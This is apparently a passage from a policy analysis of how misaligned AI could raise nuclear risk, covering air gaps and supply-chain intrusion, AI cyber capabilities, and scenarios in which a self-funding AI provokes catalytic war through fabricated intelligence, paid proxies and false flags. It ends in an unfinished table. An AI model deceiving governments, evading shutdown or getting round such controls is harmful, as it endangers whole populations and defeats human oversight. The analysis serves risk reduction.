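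Officials who don't expect an immediate nuclear attack might still feel pressure to act. American strategy includes destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons to limit the damage they could do, which requires good sensors and communications. If China kept disabling these systems, American officials might fear that it would soon be too late to limit the damage. Acton and colleagues call the time remaining the damage-limitation window.

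American attacks could cause a similar fear in China or Russia. Either country might move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and the United States might interpret this as preparation for a launch. The stakes are high because the US government threatened in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its command and warning systems.

Entanglement gives a misaligned AI more ways to affect nuclear use, since some conventional systems are probably easier to enter than purely nuclear ones. The AI might not know whether a system it had entered had a nuclear role. Acton also warns that malicious software planted in a conventional system could accidentally spread to a nuclear one, partly because attackers rarely have a complete map of how networks connect.

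The argument is strongest in wartime, because in peacetime officials who lost a satellite would have time to look for a fault. Acton and colleagues report that most Chinese and Russian analysts do not regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. Acton's group thinks this confidence makes such escalation more likely, because leaders take fewer precautions. But some Chinese specialists share the concern, and wrote a joint working paper on the subject with American specialists, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021).

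Entanglement might also restrain states, because a government has a reason to leave a satellite alone if it knows the satellite has a nuclear role. An AI would share that restraint only if it understood the satellite's role and had something to lose from a war.

Separating the systems would be the obvious remedy, but Russia would find it expensive, and China may want the ambiguity because it discourages American attacks on its conventional missiles.

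### What crosses an air gap

People sometimes use the term air gap for a system on a private line or behind a strict filter, but those are weaker protections because a connection still exists. A true air gap, with no connection at all, stops an intruder from reaching the system over a network. Other things still cross it:

- **Software updates.** Engineers have to correct faults and load new programs, which someone wrote on another computer.
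- **Removable media.** Staff carry files in and out on drives and discs.
- **Suppliers.** Chips, radios and whole computers arrive from companies whose own networks may be less secure.
- **Maintenance staff.** Technicians connect test equipment and laptops, and an intruder may have reached those first.
- **Data that operators choose to bring in.** A planning system needs maps, weather forecasts and intelligence about targets.

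The number of transfers across air gaps matters as much as the quality of each check. In a hypothetical case, suppose that 250 isolated systems each receive four updates a year, and that each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying malicious code past the inspectors. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, in a year and about 63% in ten years. Real updates are not independent. If one supplier wrote the updates for 50 of the systems, malicious code that passed inspection once could reach all 50 in a common-cause failure.

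Even if an AI gets code into an isolated system, that code can't request instructions unless something carries messages back out. A large AI model also couldn't run on a missile-control computer, which lacks the specialised chips it needs. An AI outside the gap would therefore have to write a small program in advance that could work unaided on equipment the AI might never have seen, which is a serious obstacle even for a very capable AI.

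An AI does not have to cross an air gap if the operators install it inside. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems, but the safety and security rules needed to manage this are not in place. An air gap does not protect a network from misaligned software already inside it. The gap would make it harder for the software to get out or cooperate with copies elsewhere, but it would also make the software harder for outside specialists to monitor.

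### Stuxnet and the infection of 2008

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the most famous program to cross an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it. According to most accounts, it entered on removable media, perhaps through a contractor.

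Stuxnet also sent falsely reassuring readings to the plant's monitoring equipment, as Acton notes, so the operators had trouble finding out why the centrifuges were failing. For nuclear command, this may matter more than the program's getting past the air gap, because it meant the operators could not trust their own screens.

Other isolated systems may be harder to enter. Two governments with large intelligence services apparently spent years on the operation and knew a great deal about the plant's equipment. They also failed to contain the program, which spread to roughly 100,000 other computers around the world.

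The 2008 infection was less sophisticated. Someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malicious software spread through unclassified and classified networks of Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year, and the clean-up took about 14 months. Malicious software can enter a network without being able to send data out, and public accounts don't establish whether this software sent any secrets out of the classified networks.

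A later case came closer to nuclear weapons. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. One customer that installed the update was the Department of Energy, which has an agency that builds and maintains American nuclear warheads. The department said the code had reached only its business networks. If so, the attackers got in through a trusted supplier but did not get past the separation between office computers and weapons work.

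### What US auditors found

In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the nuclear deterrent was regularly evaluated for reliability, but that most of its systems had not been tested end to end against a sophisticated cyberattack.

 The "it" here is the Pentagon, and the board urged it to begin such tests.

In the broadest audit, in October 2018, GAO reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them. In one case, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Officials nevertheless told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. GAO also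 warned that drives and discs could give access to air-gapped systems.

In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on five sites that held technical information about missile defences. Staff had left server racks unlocked, data on removable media unencrypted and known software flaws unpatched, including one from 1990. Ordinary lapses like these weaken an air gap.

In March 2021, GAO found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. In September 2022, it found that the agency responsible for nuclear warheads had put most basic security practices in place for its office computers, but not for its factory equipment or for the computing inside and around the weapons. Three of the agency's seven main contractors did not think they were responsible for checking their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

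These audits are strong evidence that military systems can be much less secure than their managers believe, but weaker evidence about nuclear command. GAO did not name the weapons in its 2018 report, and Acton judges that the networks for nuclear operations are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere. The audits are also several years old, so the Pentagon has had time to correct the problems they found.

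Some equipment has been safer because it is old. GAO reported in 2016 that a system for coordinating American nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. Few intruders would know how to attack it, and it had little connection to modern systems. The Air Force had replaced the disks by 2019. New equipment is easier to repair and monitor, but it usually contains far more software from more suppliers.

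Russian specialists disagree about whether their country's nuclear command systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. Three experts quoted by Acton, including a former general in Russia's missile forces, wrote that the systems are "isolated and highly protected" and so probably not vulnerable. Another influential Russian scholar wrote at about the same time that cyber weapons might be the most dangerous of the new threats because they could paralyse the whole command system. Neither side published evidence that would let outsiders judge which view is right.

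### How well AI could break in by late 2026

Human testers took time to find the weaknesses that auditors reported, but AI has since made this work much faster. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company showed when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 that the model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help.

In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined "critical" as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system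 given only a general goal. If OpenAI still used that definition, Astra had the kind of skill needed to attack a military network.

Governments and companies expected AI-powered cyberattacks soon. In June, Western intelligence agencies warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in August about hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Some of these companies sell security products, so they benefit if customers are worried. But in 2026, models also entered real companies' networks during tests that were supposed to be isolated, which is independent evidence that they can carry out intrusions.

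Defenders have these tools too, and the signatories of the August letter wrote that AI was already giving them new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the air gap that keeps intruders out of an isolated military system also slows repairs. A company can install a patch within hours, while the operators of such a system may need months to test one and carry it across the gap.

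The evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that AI can break into many connected systems, including some with good defences. It is much less informative about a system that the AI can neither reach nor practise on, because there is no public test of an AI against an air-gapped military network.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, advised the operators of those networks to move faster to new encryption. NSA (2026) wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The official would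 not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

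No public source ties these findings to nuclear command. NSA addressed its advice to the operators of all "national security systems", which under US law include systems for commanding military forces. Nuclear command networks are presumably included, but NSA named none of them, and general advice to upgrade is not evidence that any particular network is vulnerable. NSA also designs secret algorithms for especially sensitive traffic, and these would not necessarily share a weakness found in a public algorithm.

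Cryptography both hides the content of messages and proves where they came from. If an intruder could break the encryption, it could add to its stolen knowledge by reading messages, including old ones. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

An intruder that could forge digital signatures might get through an air gap. Many computers accept an update only if it carries a valid signature, which is mathematical proof that the supplier issued it. A malicious update with a forged signature would pass the isolated computer's check and look genuine to the technician who installed it. NSA notes that the signature checks built into equipment may be difficult to change during its lifetime, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. It is not publicly known whether the December findings affect signatures.

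### The case for isolation

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the strongest case that nuclear weapons would withstand even very advanced AI, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). They doubt that a country with artificial general intelligence could disable a rival's arsenal, partly because the weapons are so simple. The first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment, and missiles can work with technology that 1950s engineers would have recognised. The weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly.

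The arsenal is also spread across silos, bombers and submarines, and an attacker would have to deal with all of them. Greater intelligence would not make a submarine's faint noise travel further through churning seawater. Goldstein and Salib criticise the habit of imagining an AI that can do anything.

Their last argument is that states would protect their nuclear weapons better if AI seemed about to neutralise them. A country could spread launch authority among more people, in case an attacker killed the president. It could also build a "dead hand" that launched automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop it.

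This is a good argument about whether an AI could disarm a country. Goldstein and Salib concede that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders, but there are several such systems, so Acton's "pause button" seems more likely than disarmament.

The argument is much less reassuring about nuclear use. Goldstein and Salib admit that the measures they describe would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Acton makes a similar point about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. A state that feared that hackers might jam the locks could remove them, making the weapon easier to use without permission. These measures help ensure that weapons work when ordered, but they also make it more likely that weapons will go off without an order. A dead hand would be especially dangerous if an AI could corrupt the sensors or messages that controlled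 it, because no person would be there to question them.

States can also protect their networks without this drawback, for example by adding spare communication links, keeping simple backup equipment and inspecting suppliers. Goldstein and Salib's claim that states would adapt is convincing, but a frightened government might not choose the safest way to adapt.

### Why the launcher is easier to isolate than the decision

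An air gap works by keeping things out, so it gives less protection to parts of the system that must let more in to function.

| Part of the system | What has to reach it | How much isolation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Almost nothing until someone uses it | A great deal |
| Missile and launch crew | Orders, maintenance and target data | A great deal, if people check what comes in |
| Links that carry orders | Messages over long distances, by several routes | Somewhat; spare routes may help more |
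| Warning system | A constant flow of data from distant sensors | Somewhat against intruders, very little against false data from outside |
| Leader and advisers | Intelligence, news, telephone calls and written briefings | Hardly at all |

Unlike a missile, which can sit in its silo for months with almost no new information, a warning centre is useless without new data. Its operators can use private lines and inspect what arrives, but they can't refuse data from the sensors, and a private line offers no protection if the data are already false when they leave the sensor.

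Leaders need to know what a rival's army is doing, what its government has announced and what their own allies think. Most of that information comes from systems with no air gap. An official may read a report on an isolated computer, but an analyst may have written it with the help of commercial satellite images, news websites and an AI model. Any errors from those sources remain in the report when it is moved to a more secure network.

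Stricter isolation could make false information harder to detect. Officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources, often over the telephone. If a warning centre cut its outside connections to keep an AI out, its officers would have fewer independent sources to compare and would depend more on those that remained.

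## Provoking war between rival states

A misaligned AI might try to provoke two nuclear-armed states into using their weapons against each other, without tampering with missiles, warning sensors or a president's briefings. A nuclear war between two states that a third party sets off or accelerates is called a catalytic nuclear war. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction and remains unchanged.

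### From small states to terrorists

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) traces the idea of catalytic war to the late 1950s, when strategists feared that a small nuclear power would trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), which Johnson treats as seminal, describes an attack that the victim blames on the wrong state, so that retaliation leads to counter-retaliation. Other writers added scenarios with fake attacks, such as a false alert that persuades one side to strike first. Some thought a small state might want such a war because it would cripple both superpowers and leave the instigator fairly unharmed.

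In 1962, the prominent nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed catalytic war as one of four kinds of war, alongside accident, miscalculation and deliberate attack. According to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), he also warned that the spread of nuclear weapons to small nations would increase the danger of "arranged accidents".

A third party may want to cause a crisis without starting a nuclear war. In the 1980s, South Africa secretly planned to reveal its nuclear bombs if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to frighten the United States into stepping in.

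Johnson's revision replaced the small state with terrorists, criminals or hired proxies who use AI, cyberattacks and drones. They would need only what he calls "the power to get others to hurt each other", not a bomb. In one of his fictional scenarios, a group floods social media with fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival state cannot tell whether the images are real, comes under public pressure to respond, and escalates. Johnson deliberately set aside the question of why anyone would do this, and in all his scenarios people choose the target and use AI as a tool.

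### An AI as the third party

Panda drops that assumption. His September 2026 essay, which opens by asking readers to humour him, takes the idea of a "self-sovereign" AI agent, one that pays its own running costs, from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Such an agent would copy itself onto rented computers and could keep running after its original operator had disappeared.

Panda does not set out his argument formally, but it rests on four claims:

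1. A third party can start or worsen a crisis between two nuclear-armed states without access to either state's nuclear systems.
2. An AI could become a third party of this kind, with its own money and no owner able to switch it off.
3. Some goals would lead such an AI to provoke a crisis, either on purpose or as a side effect.
4. The two states might not realise in time that a third party was responsible.

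He concludes that even one such AI would create a new potential route to nuclear war, which deserves theoretical attention. He does not estimate how likely it is.

The claim about crises has the most evidence. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. A militant group based in Pakistan claimed the attack, India held Pakistan responsible, and 12 days later Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and India struck Pakistan 15 days later. Both times the fighting stopped within days. These cases show that a few attackers can lead two nuclear powers to exchange fire, but they are not clear examples of catalysis because the two governments dispute how far Pakistan was involved.

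Self-supporting AI is still a prediction. Panda says only that a plausible instance is probably getting closer. A commentary in the newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept running on OpenAI's computers. They did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain replacement hardware, so somebody could have shut them down. The commentary nevertheless calls self-sovereign AI inevitable and suggests that current models may already be capable of it. It expects these agents to support themselves through freelance work and crime. The cost of running a large model would limit how many could survive.

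An agent that a company owned and paid for could also publish a forgery or hire a stranger, so the argument does not depend entirely on self-funding. But the company might notice and stop its agent, and investigators would eventually have someone to question, while neither safeguard exists for an AI without an owner.

Motive is the weakest part of the argument. An AI that wanted to obstruct cooperation between governments could do so in other ways, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence only that agents cause harm as a side effect of a task.

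### How a provocation could work

In one of Panda's cases, an AI poses online as a human analyst who studies state B's missiles using public sources. For years its posts are accurate. Journalists cite them, and state A's intelligence agencies quietly follow the account. During a crisis, the account publishes fabricated but consistent evidence that B has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. Analysts in A give the claim a lot of weight because the source has never been wrong. They conclude that A would have less warning of an attack than they had thought, and A raises its alert level.

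This works because of the record of accuracy. By a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a source that has been right *n* times out of *n* has an estimated probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being right the next time. After 200 correct posts, that is 99.5%. But the rule assumes that the next post is produced in the same way as the earlier ones. If the AI posted accurately 200 times to make a later false post believable, the estimate does not apply to that later post.

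The AI could stop its deception at this point, because the two governments could begin reacting to each other's real military moves. B's satellites would detect that A had raised its alert level. If B responded by dispersing its own missiles, A's satellites would detect that too, and the dispersal would seem to confirm the original lie.

A good intelligence agency would try to check the claim before acting on it. Its own satellites, however, might show trucks at the base but not what was inside them. Panda concedes that the case also assumes A is not using equally capable AI to vet its sources.

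In his second case, an AI with money could, without forging anything, pay criminal gangs or militias to start violence along a disputed border between two nuclear-armed neighbours. The attackers would not have to know who was paying them, or that it was an AI. People would be killed, and the public would demand retaliation.

In a third case, the AI wants to stop A and B from regulating the computers it runs on. It attacks a network in A and makes the attack look like B's work, which is called a false flag operation. If A's officials respond by refusing to share information about AI with B, the AI has achieved its goal long before anyone considers using missiles. The AI gains nothing from any further escalation but may be unable to stop it.

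None of these cases requires a launch code, a place in a warning system or a way across an air gap. The AI acts on newspapers, border villages and office networks, and the people who later handle nuclear weapons have genuine orders from leaders entitled to give them. Better security at missile bases would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the provocation. (A false-flag attack on a satellite or network with both nuclear and conventional roles would be more dangerous, because of entanglement.)

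### Pakistan, Israel and a false news story

In December 2016 the website AWD News published an article whose headline quoted Israel's defence minister as saying that if Pakistan sent troops to Syria, "we will destroy this country with a nuclear attack". Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) noted that the article's opening paragraph contradicted its headline. The text attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post in May. According to Dunya News, the same site had earlier falsely reported that the king of Jordan had killed his wife.

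The article appeared on 20 December, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry said the next day that the report was entirely false, and Asif deleted his post.

A senior minister of a nuclear-armed state responded on Twitter to a crude fabrication, apparently without having anyone check it, although nothing obliged him to hurry. But a Twitter post commits a government to very little. The two countries were not in a crisis, and there are no reports that either moved any forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries about a similar mistake during a diplomatic crisis.

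Asif also replied in public, so Israeli officials saw his reply and corrected it. If Pakistan had instead quietly put missiles on alert, Israel would have seen the missiles without knowing about the article, so it would not have known to deny it.

### Attribution

Attribution, or working out who was responsible for an act, usually takes weeks or longer for cyberattacks. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into military computers, and some American officials suspected Iraq. Investigators took about three weeks to trace the intrusions to two teenagers in California, who were working with a young Israeli hacker. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world, disguised as an attempt to extort money. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military nearly eight months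 later.

Attackers can also plant evidence. A program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers. The following month, security researchers showed that one of the most convincing features was forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian intelligence officers with the attack.

Governments often know more than they announce, and may delay an accusation for political reasons, so attribution takes less time than the public dates suggest. Even so, India responded to the Kashmir attacks after 12 and 15 days, so a three-week investigation would have finished after the bombing had started.

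Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to expect the worst of their rival and are less likely to insist on careful attribution. In one of his scenarios, an insurgent group flies a swarm of small drones over a state's territory. The state concludes that its main rival must be responsible, because it believes no insurgent group could operate such advanced technology alone. That inference becomes much less reasonable if an AI without a government behind it can carry out operations that used to require an intelligence service.

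Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party strikes both states and leads each to blame the other. Each government would then have real damage as evidence, and would regard the other's claim that it was attacked too as a cover story.

As Panda warned, detecting the AI would not necessarily clear the rival. Suppose A's investigators find that an AI agent carried out the attack from rented servers, using money they cannot trace. A state that wanted to deny responsibility might use such an agent. If B were about as likely to use an AI as an independent AI was to act alone, the discovery would not change A's suspicion of B. Even tracing the agent to a model developed in B would prove little if the developer had published the model, since anyone could then have downloaded it. B would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty.

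To persuade A that B was not behind the AI's actions, somebody would have to show that nobody was giving the AI instructions, which is hard to prove. The best proof might be behaviour that B would have had no reason to order, such as an attack by the same AI on B's own networks, but B would have to admit that it had been attacked and share its evidence.

### Why many strategists doubted it

Cold War critics thought catalytic war was unworkable. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in 1960 that a small state could expect to be destroyed if its plot were discovered, and that this risk outweighed any gain. Kahn pointed to better warning systems and communication between the superpowers. No catalytic nuclear war has occurred.

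Iklé's objection is weaker against an AI, which has no capital city to bomb. If its copies were spread over many countries, neither victim could easily punish it. But the AI would still depend on data centres, which a large nuclear war would probably destroy.

States also have strong reasons to check who was responsible for an attack, because retaliating against the wrong nuclear power would start a war with a heavily armed state that had done nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a provocation cannot start a war by itself: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war" (Schelling, 1960, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*). In his analysis, accidents and third-party mischief are dangerous mainly when each side believes it would gain a great deal by striking first. If neither side would gain by attacking sooner, both can wait for better evidence.

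This is a convincing reason to doubt that a false flag would lead straight to a nuclear launch, but it is less convincing for the steps that might come before a launch. A government may order an air strike on evidence it would never accept for a nuclear attack, and the resulting crisis would make the next false report easier to believe.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) models how small wars might draw in great powers. It multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the conflict escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm it fail. After a provocation, several of these steps would still have to occur before it led to a wider war.

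A similar chain for a provocation might have four steps: one government believes the false evidence, it responds with force, its rival hits back harder, and both fail to stop before someone uses a nuclear weapon. If each step had a one in ten chance of following the previous one, a single provocation would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to nuclear use. An AI that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 1% chance of causing nuclear use, though repeated attempts would give investigators more evidence.

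The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why timing matters. If the two states were already exchanging fire when the AI intervened, only the last two steps would remain, and on the same assumptions the chance would be one in 100. The definition of catalytic war includes worsening an existing crisis, which seems a more realistic danger than starting a crisis from nothing.

The odds at each step also change. Kempkey and colleagues note that no small war became a war between great powers during the Cold War. They attribute this to good communication, decisions that took hours, patrons who could keep some distance from the groups they backed, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They think AI could weaken several of these restraints by shortening the time for decisions and filling the news with convincing fakes, although AI tools might also help governments manage a crisis.

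### What hotlines and agreed notices could do

A hotline is a direct link between two governments for use in emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union established theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped in June 1967, after a third party, Israel, attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. American aircraft set out towards a region where Soviet ships were also operating, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

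Schelling had described the purpose of such a message seven years earlier. Even if the two sides don't agree on what happened, it may be enough for each to confirm that it is not treating the incident as an attack, and to ask the other to take no action until the situation is clearer.

A hotline could do more against a double-sided false flag, in which each state is attacked and led to blame the other. If A calls to accuse B of an attack the previous night, and B was about to call with the same accusation, the coincidence, which neither could discover alone, would suggest to both that a third party was responsible.

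A guilty government would also telephone to deny everything, so a denial is useful only if the other side can check it. Schelling suggested keeping observers ready to go where the host country invited them and report what they saw. In the example of the false online analyst, B could invite A's observers to the base where the warheads were supposed to be, but might refuse for fear of helping A target the base later. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson also mentions reassurance through private diplomatic channels, which lets a government back down without a public retreat.

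Governments can also agree to notify each other of suspicious activity before anyone makes an accusation. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to inform each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing link for nuclear notices to ask about cyber incidents too. Neither agreement was written for independent AI, but governments could extend the practice by promising to report any AI agent of unknown ownership they found in sensitive networks. If such notices were routine in quiet years, a notice in a crisis would look less like an excuse. However, states might withhold the most useful details because these would reveal how they had detected the agent.

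Hyperdimensional proposes a different way to make attribution easier, by giving every AI agent a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as independent. A misaligned AI would not register willingly. But if cloud companies refused to rent large amounts of computing power to unidentified customers, the AI would have fewer computers to run on, and investigators would have fewer suspects.

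A hotline also helps only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not acknowledge it publicly for two days. Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI might also try to fake messages that appear to come over the hotline. One of Panda's cases involves forged messages between governments over poorly protected networks. Each government therefore needs a way to prove its identity to the other.

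Even if the two governments agreed that an AI had deceived them, their forces might still be on alert. Schelling noted that the first side to stand down would be exposed to the other, but that both would remain more prone to false alarms while they stayed on alert. He wanted rivals to work out in advance a schedule for standing down together, with steps that each side would find reassuring to take and could accept from the other.

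## What a human-only launch chain protects against

In a human-only launch chain, a launch cannot go ahead unless a person acts at every step, from deciding to use nuclear weapons to carrying out the order. Machines still transmit the messages and guide the missiles.

People who rely on a human-only launch chain often treat three claims as one: that a human gives the order, that a human can refuse it, and that a human can judge whether the reasons for it are true. Suppose a president orders a strike because an AI-written summary wrongly reports that a rival is fuelling its missiles. The launch officers could in principle refuse to turn their keys. But nobody in the chain can find out that the summary is false, because the officers have never seen it and the president has no time to check it.

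### What governments have promised

The most specific legal text is the U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2024. It establishes as U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: how weapons function, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The last phrase means that a person must act for a launch to proceed, so a system that fired unless the president objected would violate the policy.

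All three items concern the weapon or the order. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks and strategic communications, and asked only for "particular care" that it not make strategic assets easier to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, with AI allowed in early warning and final authorisation left to people. The policy is worded as "should", and the section sets no penalty and requires no inspections.

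In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed broader wording than Congress enacted. His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have made it policy to keep a human in the loop at every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the House's version of the bill also had a human-in-the-loop policy, but the Senate's had no equivalent. Singer and others describe the enacted section as a call for a human in the loop, but it contains neither that phrase nor the word "informing". An AI that slanted a president's briefing would affect how the decision was informed, not how it was executed. Even Markey's wording might not have prevented that, because an analyst who forwards an AI's summary without reading it could arguably count as a human in the loop.

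Other promises are political, and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23) quotes two of them. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or provide for any inspection, and Biden left office two months later. France and Britain go further by promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

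The General Assembly demands in the resolution that humans keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. In the preamble, it warns of "induced distortions in decision-making environments", a phrase that comes closer than anything in the other texts to describing what a misaligned AI might do to a leader.

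| Text | Force | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (2024) | US policy set out in a statute, with no penalties | Carrying out the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| French and British policy | National policy | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | Not binding | The whole command, control and communications system |

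The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sets out their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan complained that it left out risks beyond the command system.

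Governments that promise human control voted against a resolution demanding it. The most likely explanation is that most of their promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution also covers everything that informs that decision. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a general resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology, although it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. These votes are not evidence that any of these states wants a machine to launch its weapons.

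Governments added little in 2026 to their commitments on human control of nuclear weapons. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty every five years failed to address AI (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the meeting (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, University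 of Pennsylvania, 2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, offers a useful way to sort what a launch chain does. The essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about conventional forces. Soldiers can question an order, stall or refuse. If machines replaced them at every level, a corrupted order would meet no resistance on its way down, and one hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system at the top could turn the whole force. Torges thinks that nuclear states have long faced a similar problem, because a handful of people control overwhelming force, and that they developed three kinds of safeguard:

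- integrity of command, which makes forces act only on genuine orders, through authentication codes and well-protected communications;
- containment, which limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach and avoids weaknesses that all the parts share;
- soundness of command, which checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one party's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

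A misaligned AI could attack the chain by sending a false order, by deceiving a leader into giving a real one, or by deceiving a crew about its situation, for example by convincing a submarine's officers that their government no longer exists. The safeguards perform very differently in the three cases.

| | False order | Deceived leader | Deceived crew |
|---|---|---|---|
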